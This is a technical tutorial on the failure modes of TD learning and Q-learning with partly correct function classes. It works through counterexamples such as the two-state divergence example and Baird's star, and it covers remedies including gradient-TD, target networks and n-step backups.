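# When TD and Q-learning fail because the function class is only partly correct

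## What do TD and Q-learning compute, and in what ways can their function class be partly correct?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions from records of where earlier decisions led. Many of its methods estimate the value of a situation, which is how much reward a decision-maker can expect to collect from then on. Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates these values for one fixed way of acting, while Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates them for the best way. Both methods correct the estimate for one situation by comparing it with their estimate for the next.

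In a small problem, the program can store a separate number for every situation, and TD and Q-learning then converge to the right values under mild conditions. Large problems have too many situations for this. Jamieson's *Linear Function Approximation* puts the number of possible Atari screens at about 10^60,000. The program therefore has to choose its estimates from a restricted family of functions, the function class F, which lets it apply what it learns in one situation to others. Such a class is seldom exactly right, but it may be partly right, for instance because it contains the true values or because it is accurate in the situations that matter. A class that contains the right answer is enough for ordinary regression, given sufficient data, but not for TD and Q-learning.

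### States, policies and values

The standard model of a decision problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function r(s,a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step the learner observes the state s, takes an action a, receives the reward r(s,a) and moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. A reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps ahead that rewards still matter, which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

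A policy π is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. Three functions describe how good policies are:

- V^π(s) is the expected discounted total reward from state s onward under π.
- Q^π(s,a) is the same total when the first action is a and π chooses all later ones.
- Q*(s,a) is the highest such total that any policy can reach. A policy that takes the action with the largest Q* in every state (the greedy policy for Q*) is optimal.

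The Bellman backup links the value of a state to the value of its successor. For any function f, the backup for a policy π is

(T^π f)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[f(s′,a′)], with a′ drawn from π,

and the optimality backup T replaces f(s′,a′) with the maximum of f(s′,·) over actions. Q^π is the only function that T^π leaves unchanged, and Q* is the only one that T leaves unchanged. Each backup also shrinks the largest gap between any two functions to at most γ times its size. A program that knows the MDP and repeats the backup from any starting guess therefore closes in on the true values. This guarantee covers exact backups, stored in full. Forcing each result back into a restricted class can undo the shrinking.

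In practice the program does not know the MDP and must learn from data. An online learner collects its own data by acting. An offline learner receives a fixed set of transitions (s, a, r, s′) logged by some other policy and cannot collect more. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as cases where people are part of the environment, so experiments have real consequences and accurate simulators are hard to build. Fixed data also makes errors harder to correct, because an offline learner that overrates an action cannot try it and find out, as an online learner would tend to do.

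### The updates

Most of the theory concerns linear classes, where f(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θ. Here φ(s,a) is a fixed list of d numbers, the features of the state-action pair, and θ is a list of d weights to learn. If each pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others, the linear class is equivalent to the full table.

For a transition (s, a, r, s′) and a next action a′ drawn from π, TD(0), the one-step form of TD learning, changes the weights by

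θ ← θ + α · [r + γ φ(s′,a′)·θ − φ(s,a)·θ] · φ(s,a),

where α is the step size. The first two terms in the bracket form the target, and the bracket as a whole measures how far the present estimate falls short of it. Q-learning makes the same change with γ · max φ(s′,a′)·θ, the maximum running over all actions a′, in place of the policy's own next action. In both rules the weights appear inside the target. Researchers call this bootstrapping.

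The fitted versions replace the small steps with a series of complete regressions. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) starts from some function f₀ in F. In round k, it picks the function in F that minimizes the average squared distance to the targets r + γ f_{k−1}(s′,π) over the dataset, where f(s′,π) is the average of f(s′,a′) under π. Fitted Q-iteration (FQI) does the same, but replaces this average with the maximum over next actions. Jiang and Xie treat the fitted algorithms as theoretical prototypes of methods used in practice, including deep Q-networks.

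TD takes one step towards its target where FQE fits its target fully, but fitted methods are not simply more thorough versions of incremental ones. *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Greenwald and Parr, 2025) shows that, with linearly independent features, TD and the fitted method solve the same system of linear equations but approach the solution differently, and convergence of one does not imply convergence of the other.

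*A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lee and Lim, 2026) gives two small examples in which one update converges and the other diverges. The first has two states, a single action, no rewards and γ = 0.9, and both states lead to state 2. The features are 1 for state 1 and −10 for state 2, and 99% of the data come from state 1. All true values are zero, so θ = 0 is exactly right. The fitted update multiplies θ by about −4.03 in every round and diverges from any other starting point, while the averaged incremental update with α = 0.1 reaches zero in one step. The second example has one state that leads back to itself, with feature 10 and α = 0.5. There the fitted update multiplies θ by 0.9 and converges, while the incremental update multiplies it by −4 and diverges. The second failure is milder because the incremental multiplier is 1 − 10α, so any step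 size below 0.2 makes that update converge, whereas the fitted update has no step size to reduce.

Monte Carlo regression is the natural comparison because it doesn't bootstrap. After an episode ends, it adds up the discounted rewards that followed each visited pair and fits F to these totals by least squares. The totals don't depend on the weights being fitted, so this is ordinary regression and has the usual guarantees. But the totals describe the policy that generated the data. To evaluate a different policy, one must reweight whole trajectories, and Jiang and Xie show that these importance weights can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. If the logged policy chose uniformly between two actions and the new policy is deterministic, a matching trajectory of 20 steps gets a weight of 2^20, about a million, and every other trajectory gets zero.

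### The targets on a three-step chain

Take a chain of three states, A → B → C → end, with γ = 0.9. The first two steps pay nothing and the step out of C pays 10. At B there is also a second action, "leave", which ends the episode at once with a reward of 4. Under the policy that always goes on, the true values are 8.1 for A, 9 for going on at B, and 10 for C. Suppose the program currently estimates 5 for A, 6 for going on at B, 8 for leaving at B, and 7 for C, and the data hold one episode that ran through all three states. The methods then form these targets:

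| Method | Target at A | Target at B (go on) | Target at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD(0) or FQE, for the policy that goes on | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 | 10 |
| Q-learning or FQI | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 | 10 |
| Monte Carlo regression | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

Only the Monte Carlo targets are right from the start. The bootstrapped targets become right later, as the correct value at C passes back to the earlier states. With a full table and all estimates starting at zero, FQE gets C right in round one, B in round two and A in round three. The Q-learning target at A also depends on the estimate of 8 for leaving at B, which is twice the true value and which no transition in the data can correct.

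### Realizability, completeness and coverage

Theorems about these methods make assumptions about both the function class and the data. The basic assumption about the class is realizability, meaning that F contains the function to be learned. Realizability has several versions, some stronger than others, and the chain gives an example of each. We list the chain's values in the order A, B (go on), B (leave), C.

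- Realizability for one policy requires Q^π to be in F for that π. The class of all multiples θ · (8.1, 9, 4, 10) satisfies it for the policy that goes on, at θ = 1.
- Q*-realizability requires Q* to be in F. The same class satisfies this too, since going on is optimal.
- All-policy realizability requires Q^π to be in F for every π. The multiples fail here, because A is worth only 3.6 under the policy that leaves. Giving A a weight of its own repairs this.

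Bellman completeness is a stronger condition, which requires the backup of every function in F to be in F too. The one-weight class doesn't satisfy it, because the backup of θ · (8.1, 9, 4, 10) for the policy that goes on is (8.1θ, 9θ, 4, 10), which is a multiple of the original list only when θ = 1. A class with one free weight for A, another for going on at B, and a third that scales the pair (4, 10) is complete, since every backup puts exactly 4 and 10 in those two places. As Jamieson notes, completeness implies realizability, because repeated backups starting from the zero function reach Q* without leaving the class.

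Adding functions to the class can only help realizability, but it can destroy completeness. Jiang and Xie point this out, as does Che (2025) in *A Tutorial*. In the chain, a class whose only member is (8.1, 9, 4, 10) is complete because the backup returns that same function, but adding all its multiples makes the class incomplete. A richer class, the usual remedy for a poor fit, can therefore make matters worse.

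Coverage is the corresponding assumption about the data. Its most common measure is the concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair occurs in the dataset. A policy that spends 30% of its time on a pair that makes up 1% of the data has a coefficient of at least 30. A theorem may assume that the coefficient is bounded for one policy or for all policies. A weaker condition, feature coverage, requires only that the features in the data span the feature space, which Che describes as sufficient for supervised learning when the function class contains the target.

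Feature coverage can guarantee very little when a method bootstraps. Suppose the chain's data includes transitions from A and from going on at B, but none out of C. Feature coverage still holds because the single feature is present. However, FQE with the one-weight class returns whatever θ it started with, because the reward of 10 never enters a target. Regression onto the true values of the same two pairs would find θ = 1 immediately. Requiring finite concentrability would rule out this dataset, because the policy visits C and the dataset does not, which makes the ratio infinite.

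### Four ways to be partly correct

First, a class can contain the target function without containing the backups that lead to it, as the chain's one-weight class does. FQE needs every regression in its series to be well specified, but realizability guarantees this only for the last. FQE can diverge even with infinite data, exact minimization and a one-weight linear class that contains Q^π, a result Jiang and Xie credit to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996). Incompleteness is not always harmful, however. On the chain, with equal numbers of transitions from A, from going on at B and from C, each round of FQE shrinks the error in θ to about 59% of its previous size. The error also shrinks for any other mixture of the three that includes C.

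In other problems, the function class is accurate on some states and wrong on others. *PC-PG* (2020), a paper on exploration, gives an example. One action in the start state earns 1/2 and ends the episode. The other leads into a large binary tree of states, where the features may be arbitrarily bad. The features on the good side do not overlap with those in the tree, so a fit confined to the good side is exact. But Q-learning backs up its estimate of the tree into the start state, and if that estimate is too high, the learner chooses the action that leads into the tree. The paper argues that no existing guarantee rules out this outcome, but it does not prove that Q-learning must fail.

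A function class may also capture a good policy without capturing the correct values. Choosing well requires only that the best action have the highest estimate, so a class may contain a function whose greedy policy is excellent even if it contains no function with the correct values. A class that can't express the optimal policy may still contain a fairly good one. *ConQUR* (2020) restates an example of this from Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018), in which the best greedy policy in the class is worth 0.5 but Q-learning with mostly greedy exploration settles on one worth 0.3. The cause is delusional bias, an error that arises when backed-up values assume combinations of actions that no single greedy policy in the class can take.

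Finally, a class can be slightly wrong everywhere, with some member within a small distance ε of the target at every state-action pair. This is the realistic case. Jiang and Xie note that approximation errors enter the final bounds as added terms, but for methods that bootstrap, the bounds need F to contain a function close to Q^π and the backups of functions in F to lie close to F. The largest distance from such a backup to F is called the inherent Bellman error. A small ε does not guarantee a small inherent Bellman error, so it does not guarantee an error of about ε in the result. Steier's (2025) survey, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, lists offline learning with a misspecified class among the problems that remain poorly understood.

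### Three kinds of failure

The most visible failure is divergence, in which the weights grow without limit. Whether it happens depends on the data as much as on the function class. In *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) prove that the expected squared size of the weights stays bounded when Q-learning with a linear class keeps collecting data under a randomized version of its current policy. The proof does not assume completeness, but it does require conditions on the step sizes, the amount of randomness and how that randomness depends on the weights. A learner with a fixed log has no such guarantee. Even when the weights stay bounded, the estimates may be very poor.

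Convergence to wrong values is harder to notice, because training looks normal. Suppose the class for the chain contains only constant functions, and the data contain equal numbers of transitions from A, from going on at B and from C. Monte Carlo regression returns the average of the true values, 9.03. FQE settles at 8.33, as does TD with a suitable step size. More data can't close the gap, because the targets are built on an estimate that the class forces to be wrong. A resting point of Q-learning is a function that equals the best fit in F to its own backup. Lee and Lim point out that, because of the maximum in the backup, the equation for this point may have no solution or several.

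Of these failures, only a bad policy reduces reward, and it can occur without either of the others. Wrong values often do no damage. On the chain, any positive θ in the one-weight class ranks going on above leaving, even if every value is ten times too small. The reverse case is more troubling. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification in Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Sutton, 2020) describes a program that evaluates its current policy, switches to the greedy policy for those values, and repeats. From the start, a left route through states B and D is worth 0 and a right route through C and E is worth 2. The class assigns one number to both B and E, and another to both C and D.

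While the program takes the right route, it correctly learns that C is worth 2 and E is worth 3. B then also gets 3, so left looks better and the program switches. On the left, it correctly learns that B is worth 0 and D is worth −1. C now gets −1, so the program stays on the left permanently. It ends with the worst policy available, even though the class can express the best one. Its values are exact on every state it visits after the start. Bootstrapping does not cause this failure, because the program fits true returns.

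All these examples are counterexamples. One failing problem is enough to refute a guarantee that a method succeeds on every problem that meets certain assumptions. According to Che, theorists find a failure, strengthen the assumptions until an algorithm provably works, then weaken them again until a new failure appears. Some of these results show that a single algorithm fails. Lower bounds show that for every algorithm, some problem within the assumptions requires an impractical amount of data. Neither type of result measures how often failure occurs in practice, which takes experiments. Jiang and Xie report that researchers commonly observe divergence when they train deep networks with these methods.

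## Why can TD diverge when the true value function is in the class?

*Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996) gives the classic example of divergence when the class contains the true value function. The example has two states and one action. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and every reward is zero. The class has a single weight w, and gives state 1 the value w and state 2 the value 2w. All true values are zero, so w = 0 represents them exactly.

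### Two states and one weight

Suppose the data contain the two transitions equally often. Both end in state 2, which the program currently values at 2w, so both targets equal 2γw. FQE picks the new weight w′ that minimizes

½(w′ − 2γw)² + ½(2w′ − 2γw)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5w′ = 6γw. Each round multiplies w by 6γ/5, so FQE diverges from every nonzero initial w when γ > 5/6.

TD has the same threshold. Its average update is the step size α times the sum, over both states, of the data weight, the feature and the TD error:

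½ · 1 · (2γw − w) + ½ · 2 · (2γw − 2w) = ½(6γ − 5)w.

For γ above 5/6 this has the same sign as w, so every step leads away from zero, however small α is. Below 5/6, sufficiently small steps lead to zero. With γ = 0.95, a start at w = 1 and α = 0.1 for TD, the first five rounds are:

| Round | w under FQE | FQE's estimates for states 1 and 2 | Next target for both states | w under averaged TD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
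| 0 | 1.000 | 1.00 and 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.140 | 1.14 and 2.28 | 2.17 | 1.035 |
| 2 | 1.300 | 1.30 and 2.60 | 2.47 | 1.071 |
| 3 | 1.482 | 1.48 and 2.96 | 2.81 | 1.109 |
| 4 | 1.689 | 1.69 and 3.38 | 3.21 | 1.148 |
| 5 | 1.925 | 1.93 and 3.85 | 3.66 | 1.188 |

The first row shows the cause. The target of 1.9 is 0.9 above the estimate for state 1 and 0.1 below the estimate for state 2. The states share one weight, and state 2's feature is twice as large, so state 1 pushes w up in proportion to 0.9 × 1 while state 2 pushes it down in proportion to 0.1 × 2. The net effect is to increase w. This raises the estimated value of state 2, which both targets use, so the targets rise too.

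Whether w diverges depends on how often each state appears in the data. If state 1 makes up a share p, each FQE iteration multiplies w by γ(4 − 2p)/(4 − 3p). At γ = 0.95, this factor exceeds 1 when p is above 2/11 (about 18%). *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) covers the extreme case of p = 0.99 and γ = 0.99, where TD's average update is about +0.97αw. If γ is 1/2 or less, FQE does not diverge for any mixture of the two states.

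### Why the weighting of the data matters

Each round of FQE has two steps. The backup takes the current function out of the class, and the regression projects the result back to the nearest member. Neither step is unstable alone. The backup shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ, and the projection never increases a function's mean square over the data. But the backup can increase the mean square, and the projection can increase the largest error.

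We can draw the example in a plane, with the value of state 1 on one axis and the value of state 2 on the other. The class is the line through the origin and (1, 2). At γ = 0.95, the backup moves the point (1, 2) to (1.9, 1.9), which reduces the largest coordinate from 2 to 1.9. The projection then moves the point to (1.14, 2.28), which raises the largest coordinate to 2.28. The backup increases the point's Euclidean distance from the origin by 20%, and the projection reduces the new distance by only 5% because the line is at a small angle to the diagonal, where the backed-up point lies.

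The conflict disappears if the backup also shrinks the average squared size. For the difference f between any two value functions, and a data distribution d over states, the argument takes one line:

E_d[(E[f(s′) | s])²] ≤ E_d[f(s′)²] = E_d[f(s)²].

The inequality holds because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. The equality needs the next state s′ to have the same distribution as s, which is true when d is the policy's stationary distribution. The backup then shrinks differences by a factor of γ in a norm where the projection cannot increase them, so the two steps together shrink them too. In the two-state example, the policy eventually stays in state 2, but the data give that state only half the weight. The average squared value is 2.5w² over the data but 4w² over the next states, so the equality fails.

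Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, turned this argument into a convergence theorem for TD. The conference version, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, states it for a finite Markov chain under these conditions:

- The program learns from one endless trajectory of the policy it evaluates, and the chain's stationary distribution gives every state positive probability.
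- The features are linearly independent.
- The step sizes are positive, fixed in advance and non-increasing. Their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite.

TD then converges with probability 1 to the only function in the class that equals the projection of its own backup. If the class contains the true values, this projected fixed point is the true value function. The next section covers how far the fixed point can be from the true values when the class does not contain them.

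The theorem does not apply to the two-state chain because the policy never returns to state 1, but it does apply if state 2 leads back to state 1 with probability 0.1. The chain then spends 1/11 of its time in state 1. With γ = 0.95 and the states weighted by how often the chain visits them, each FQE iteration multiplies w by 0.93, so FQE converges, as TD does. With equal weights, each iteration multiplies w by 1.10, and FQE diverges.

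TD can diverge with other weights too. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy report that for any stationary distribution and any different sampling distribution, there is a chain with that stationary distribution and a linear class for which TD diverges. TD may still be safe on a particular problem with mildly mismatched data, as it is here for p below 18%. They also built a smooth nonlinear class on which TD diverges, though they called it somewhat contrived.

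Researchers have looked for problem structure that would make plain off-policy TD converge. *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) studies reversible chains, whose long-run behavior looks the same run forwards or backwards. Reversibility alone can't guarantee convergence, because every two-state chain with a positive stationary distribution is reversible, including the modified one above, which diverges under equal weights. A guarantee also has to limit the discount factor or the mismatch between the data and the policy.

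### The deadly triad

Sutton and Barto's textbook calls the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the deadly triad. Data are off-policy when they come from a policy other than the one being evaluated. In the two-state example, removing any one of the three restores convergence. Replacing function approximation with a full table stores the two values separately, so the backup shrinks them without any projection. Monte Carlo regression avoids bootstrapping by fitting the observed returns, which are all zero, so it finds w = 0 in one fit. Weighting the data by the policy's own distribution makes each FQE iteration multiply w by γ, so w shrinks to zero.

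When the triad is present, divergence is possible but not certain. At γ = 0.8 and equal weights, all three ingredients are present, yet FQE converges because each round multiplies w by 0.96. The triad also does not account for the quality of the function class, which is flawed in the two-state example. The class is realizable but not Bellman complete, because the backup of (w, 2w) is (2γw, 2γw), which lies outside the class unless w = 0. However, TD can diverge even when the class is Bellman complete.

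### Baird's star

Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample is a star, which textbooks usually draw with six upper states and one lower state. A "solid" action leads from any state to the lower one, and a "dashed" action leads to one of the six upper states at random. All rewards are zero. The logged policy picks the dashed action with probability 6/7 and the solid one with probability 1/7, so it visits all seven states equally often. The policy to evaluate always picks the solid action, so it stays in the lower state. Importance weights of 7 for solid actions and 0 for dashed ones correct for the difference in actions between the two policies, but not for the difference in how often they visit each state.

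The class is linear with eight weights. The estimate is 2wᵢ + w₈ for upper state i and w₇ + 2w₈ for the lower state. Each of the weights w₁ to w₇ affects only one state's estimate, so for any value of w₈, they can be set to give the seven states any values. The feature matrix therefore has rank 7, the number of states. Because the class contains every value function on the star, including every backup, it is Bellman complete and its inherent Bellman error is zero.

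TD diverges all the same. Write u for the common value of the upper states and x for the value of the lower one. An error of 1 at an upper state changes that state's own value by 5α (from 2² + 1²), each other upper value by α, and the lower value by 2α. Averaged over the seven equally frequent states, one TD step changes the values by α/7 times

- 10(γx − u) − 2(1 − γ)x for u,
- 12(γx − u) − 5(1 − γ)x for x.

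This is a linear system in u and x with trace 17γ − 15 and determinant 26(1 − γ), which is always positive. Small errors grow when the trace is positive, which happens when γ exceeds 15/17, or about 0.88. Differences among the upper states decay to zero and don't affect this result.

With γ = 0.99 and the usual starting weights, which are 1 except for w₇ = 10, the upper states start at 3 and the lower one at 12. The target for every state is 11.88, so each upper value is 8.88 too low and the lower value is 0.12 too high. With α = 0.01, the first averaged step raises the upper values to about 3.13, but it also raises the lower value to 12.15, because all the states share w₈ and that weight has a coefficient of 2 in the lower state's value. In the long run, the upper values stay at about 85% of the lower value, below their target of 99%, and all the values double about every 290 steps.

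Exact FQE does not diverge with this class. It can match any seven targets, so from the same start the first round gives every state 11.88, and each later round multiplies all the values by 0.99. This holds for any data weights that include every state. TD behaves differently because its steps depend on how the states share parameters, while the result of an exact regression depends only on the functions in the class. Replacing Baird's features with one indicator per state leaves the class unchanged, but TD then converges.

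TD can still diverge with seven weights instead of eight. Dropping w₇, so that the lower state's estimate is 2w₈, leaves seven independent features that can still represent every value function, and the same calculation gives divergence for γ above 7/8.

Baird's result therefore isn't evidence of misspecification, and when TD diverges on a real problem, the class may still be adequate. The same applies to Q-learning. *Online Target Q-Learning with Reverse Experience Replay* (Agarwal, Jain and colleagues, 2021) cites Baird for the failure of Q-learning to converge even in linear MDPs, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features and linear classes are therefore complete.

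### Gradient-TD methods

TD treats its bootstrapped target as a constant, so its update doesn't follow the gradient of a fixed objective and may not make progress. Gradient-TD methods descend the true gradient of a chosen objective. For GTD2, this is the mean-square projected Bellman error, which is half the average squared gap between the current estimate and the projection of its backup. In the two-state example with γ = 0.95, the projected backup of w is 1.14w, so the gap is proportional to w and the objective is 0.0245w². Its only minimum is at w = 0, which a gradient method with suitable step sizes reaches from any start. The gradient contains a product of two averages, which a single transition can't estimate without bias, so GTD2 also learns a second set of weights.

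Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, state that GTD2 and the related algorithm TDC converge to the projected fixed point under off-policy data. Gradient-TD therefore removes the instability while keeping the same fixed point as TD. The usual proof also requires a matrix built from the features, the data weights and the transitions to be nonsingular. In the two-state example, that matrix is the number (6γ − 5)/2. It is zero at γ = 5/6, where every w equals its own projected backup and the objective is flat. Learning is slow when γ is near 5/6 because the objective is almost flat.

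*R-GTD* (Na and Lee, 2026) removes the assumption by adding a penalty on the size of the estimates and allowing a small, penalized violation of the fixed-point equation. It proves convergence to a unique solution even when the matrix is singular, but that solution can still be wrong when the class contains the true value function. For example, if the two transitions have rewards of −2/3 and 1/3 and γ = 5/6, the true values are 1 and 2, which the class represents at w = 1. With equal data weights, every w still satisfies the projected equation, and R-GTD's formula selects w = 0, which gives the wrong value for both states.

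The guarantees are weaker for nonlinear function classes. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that gradient-TD methods also converge off-policy with nonlinear functions, but that no existing work shows they reach a global solution. For control, Agarwal and colleagues report that Greedy-GQ, a 2010 method by Maei and colleagues, converges to some point instead of diverging.

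### Target networks and reverse replay

Deep Q-networks instead use a second copy of the weights, called the target network. The program computes all targets from this copy while it trains the original, and periodically overwrites the copy with the trained weights. It also stores past transitions and trains on random draws from them, a technique called experience replay. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that deep Q-learning contains the whole triad, and that these two techniques made it stable enough in practice without removing the underlying risk of divergence.

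Kang proves what the target network does in the cleanest case. If training converges fully between refreshes, the sequence of target weights is exactly the sequence that fitted iteration produces. This cures Baird's star, since FQE converges there. It doesn't cure the two-state example, where FQE diverges. Refreshing earlier doesn't help either. For step sizes below 0.4, N steps between refreshes multiply w by

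1 + [1 − (1 − 2.5α)^N] · (6γ/5 − 1),

which is greater than 1 for every N once γ passes 5/6. A target network can even do harm. In Lee and Lim's first example, where only the fitted update diverges, training to convergence between refreshes would turn success into divergence.

Guarantees for linear Q-learning with target networks have therefore relied on extra modifications or assumptions. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) groups the earlier results by what they add. Some methods use projections and regularization, and converge to the solution of a regularized problem instead of the original one. Others combine a target network with truncation, which cuts estimates off at a preset bound. A third group uses more weights than the data require, and its results mainly cover value estimation under further structural assumptions. The paper studies plain periodic and gradual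 target updates, whose stabilizing effect the usual theory doesn't fully explain.

The truncated version is provably stable. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) shows that it needs roughly 1/ε² samples for an accuracy of ε, up to a function approximation error. This error can be large even when the class contains the true value function. Suppose that in the two-state example we know only that rewards lie between −1 and 1, so we truncate values at ±20 for γ = 0.95. Starting from w = 1, fitted iteration with truncated targets increases w until the estimate for state 2 reaches the bound. Both targets are then 19, and w settles at 11.4, which gives an estimate of 11.4 for a state whose true value is zero. The error term in such a theorem must therefore measure more than the distance from the true values to the class, which is zero here.

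Completeness is the assumption that makes target networks work without a remainder of this kind. Agarwal and colleagues combine a target network with reverse experience replay in an algorithm called Q-Rex. It collects consecutive transitions in a buffer and trains on them from last to first, leaving a gap between buffers so that they are nearly independent. Consecutive transitions are correlated, and going backwards lets the proof control the resulting noise in a way that forward order does not. The theorem assumes that:

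- the inherent Bellman error is zero, with features of length at most 1 and rewards between 0 and 1;
- the logged policy's chain forgets its starting point exponentially fast and settles into one stationary distribution;
- the data cover every direction of the feature space, with average squared feature at least 1/κ in each direction.

Q-Rex then finds Q* to within ε at every state-action pair with high probability. The number of samples grows in proportion to κ and to 1/((1 − γ)⁵ε²), ignoring logarithms and a term for how quickly the chain mixes. The factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵ alone is 10¹⁰ at γ = 0.99, so the result is more a proof of what is possible than a guide to practical sample sizes. If the inherent Bellman error is a small ζ instead of zero, the Q-Rex paper predicts an additional error of order κζ/(1 − γ). The paper also reports that Q-Rex resolves Baird's star counterexample, which it can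 do because the function class there is complete. The guarantee does not cover the two-state class, whose inherent Bellman error is infinite because the nearest member to the backup of (w, 2w) misses it by 2γw/3, which grows without limit as w does.

### Looking further ahead

Longer backups can prevent divergence without changing the two-state class. If the target looks n steps ahead before using an estimate, FQE multiplies w by 6γⁿ/5, which is below 1 for large enough n. At γ = 0.95, four steps suffice. *Analysis of Off-Policy n-Step TD-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves more generally that, for policy evaluation, off-policy TD with linear functions converges to useful solutions once n is large enough.

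Carvalho, Santos and Melo (2023) prove a similar result for Q-learning in *Multi-Bellman operator for convergence of Q-learning with linear function approximation*, assuming that the data distribution is fixed and covers every state-action pair, and that the features are linearly independent under it. They tested the two-state example at γ = 0.9 and needed n = 4 to reach the correct values. The multiplier is already below 1 at n = 2, where it is 0.972, but with their learning rate of 0.01 the averaged update would then shrink w by only 0.07% per step. To compute the maximum over actions, their algorithm tries every sequence of n actions from each sampled next state. This requires a simulator or a learned model of the environment, and with ten actions and n = 4 it means trying 10,000 sequences per update.

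## How far can TD magnify a small error in the class?

A proof that TD converges does not show that its final estimates are good. If the class contains the true values, the fixed point is correct except in singular cases. If the class contains only a close approximation, TD's error is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest error the class allows when the data come from the policy being evaluated, but no such multiple exists for other data.

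### The on-policy guarantee

Let V be the true value function, v the fixed point of TD, and ΠV the best approximation to V in the class. Errors are measured in the on-policy norm, the root mean square over states weighted by how often the policy visits them. Write P for the operation that replaces a function by its average over next states. Since V equals its own backup and v equals the projection of its own backup, the rewards cancel in the difference:

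ΠV − v = γ ΠP(V − v).

On-policy, neither P nor Π can increase the norm, so ‖ΠV − v‖ ≤ γ‖V − v‖. The error V − ΠV is perpendicular to the class, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖V − v‖² = ‖V − ΠV‖² + ‖ΠV − v‖² ≤ ‖V − ΠV‖² + γ²‖V − v‖².

Rearranging gives ‖V − v‖ ≤ ‖V − ΠV‖ / √(1 − γ²), the bound of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. The factor 1/√(1 − γ²) is 2.3 for γ = 0.9 and 7.1 for γ = 0.99. The bound limits an average over states, so single states can have larger errors. A state that takes up 1% of the policy's time can be off by ten times the root mean square error.

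Monte Carlo regression has a factor of 1 in the limit of infinite data, although its targets are noisier than TD's. *Optimal oracle inequalities for solving projected fixed-point equations* (Mou, Pananjady and Wainwright, 2020) shows that when the states far outnumber the samples, no estimator that learns from independently drawn single transitions has a better worst-case factor than TD's 1/√(1 − γ²). The proof uses the birthday paradox, since so few samples rarely contain the same state twice. With many more samples than states, a program can estimate the whole chain, solve it exactly and project the answer onto the class, which brings the factor close to 1. The paper also shows that TD does much better than the worst case on many individual problems.

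### A sign flip on the two-state chain

The proof relies on P not increasing the norm, which may not hold off-policy. The two-state chain from the previous section, with its estimates w and 2w, shows how much this matters. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the rewards make the true values 1 and 2 + δ. The class is exactly right at w = 1 when δ = 0, and off by about 2.5% in one state when δ = 0.05.

Those true values require rewards of −0.8 − 0.9δ in state 1 and 0.2 + 0.1δ in state 2. If a share p of the data comes from state 1, TD stops moving when

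p(−0.8 − 0.9δ + 0.8w) + 2(1 − p)(0.2 + 0.1δ − 0.2w) = 0.

Collecting the terms in w gives Aw = A + δ(0.2 − 1.1p), where A = 0.4 − 1.2p, and therefore

w − 1 = δ(0.2 − 1.1p) / A.

TD is stable whenever A is positive, which means p below 1/3. But A also divides the error, so the fixed point gets worse without limit as p approaches 1/3 from the stable side. With δ = 0.05, the best w is about 1.02 for every p in the table, and TD finds the following:

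| Share p of data from state 1 | A | w under TD | Estimates for states 1 and 2 | TD's error relative to the best in the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 1.016 | 1.02 and 2.03 | 2.3 times |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.994 | 0.99 and 1.99 | 5.2 times |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.838 | 0.84 and 1.68 | 25 times |
| 0.33 | 0.004 | −1.04 | −1.04 and −2.08 | 264 times |
| 0.333 | 0.0004 | −19.8 | −19.8 and −39.6 | 2,650 times |

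At p = 0.33 TD converges, but both estimates have the wrong sign. A program choosing between entering this chain and stopping for a reward of zero would stop, and miss out on a value of 1. The magnification factor in the last column doesn't depend on δ, so a better class would reduce TD's error proportionally without changing the factor.

These numbers are an illustration, with p chosen to put A close to zero. At δ = 0.05, the sign flips only for p between about 0.327 and 0.333. TD also becomes very slow near the singular point, which is a warning sign. At p = 0.33 and a step size of 0.1, it takes about 1,700 averaged steps to halve the distance to the fixed point. Milder magnification doesn't require such a carefully chosen p. At p = 0.3, the factor is 25, ten times the on-policy limit.

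Scherrer (2010), in *Should one compute the Temporal Difference fix point*, studied the same chain with equal data from both states and found that TD's relative error grows without limit as γ approaches 5/6. Kolter (2011), in *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD*, gave the general result using a two-state chain in which each state leads to either state with probability 1/2. The true values are 1 and 1.05, the features are 1 and 1.05 + ε, and γ is 0.99. For any ε above zero and any constant C, some data distribution makes TD's error larger than C, although the best error in the class is at most ε. The error blows up when about 71% of the data come from state 1, where the policy spends half its time.

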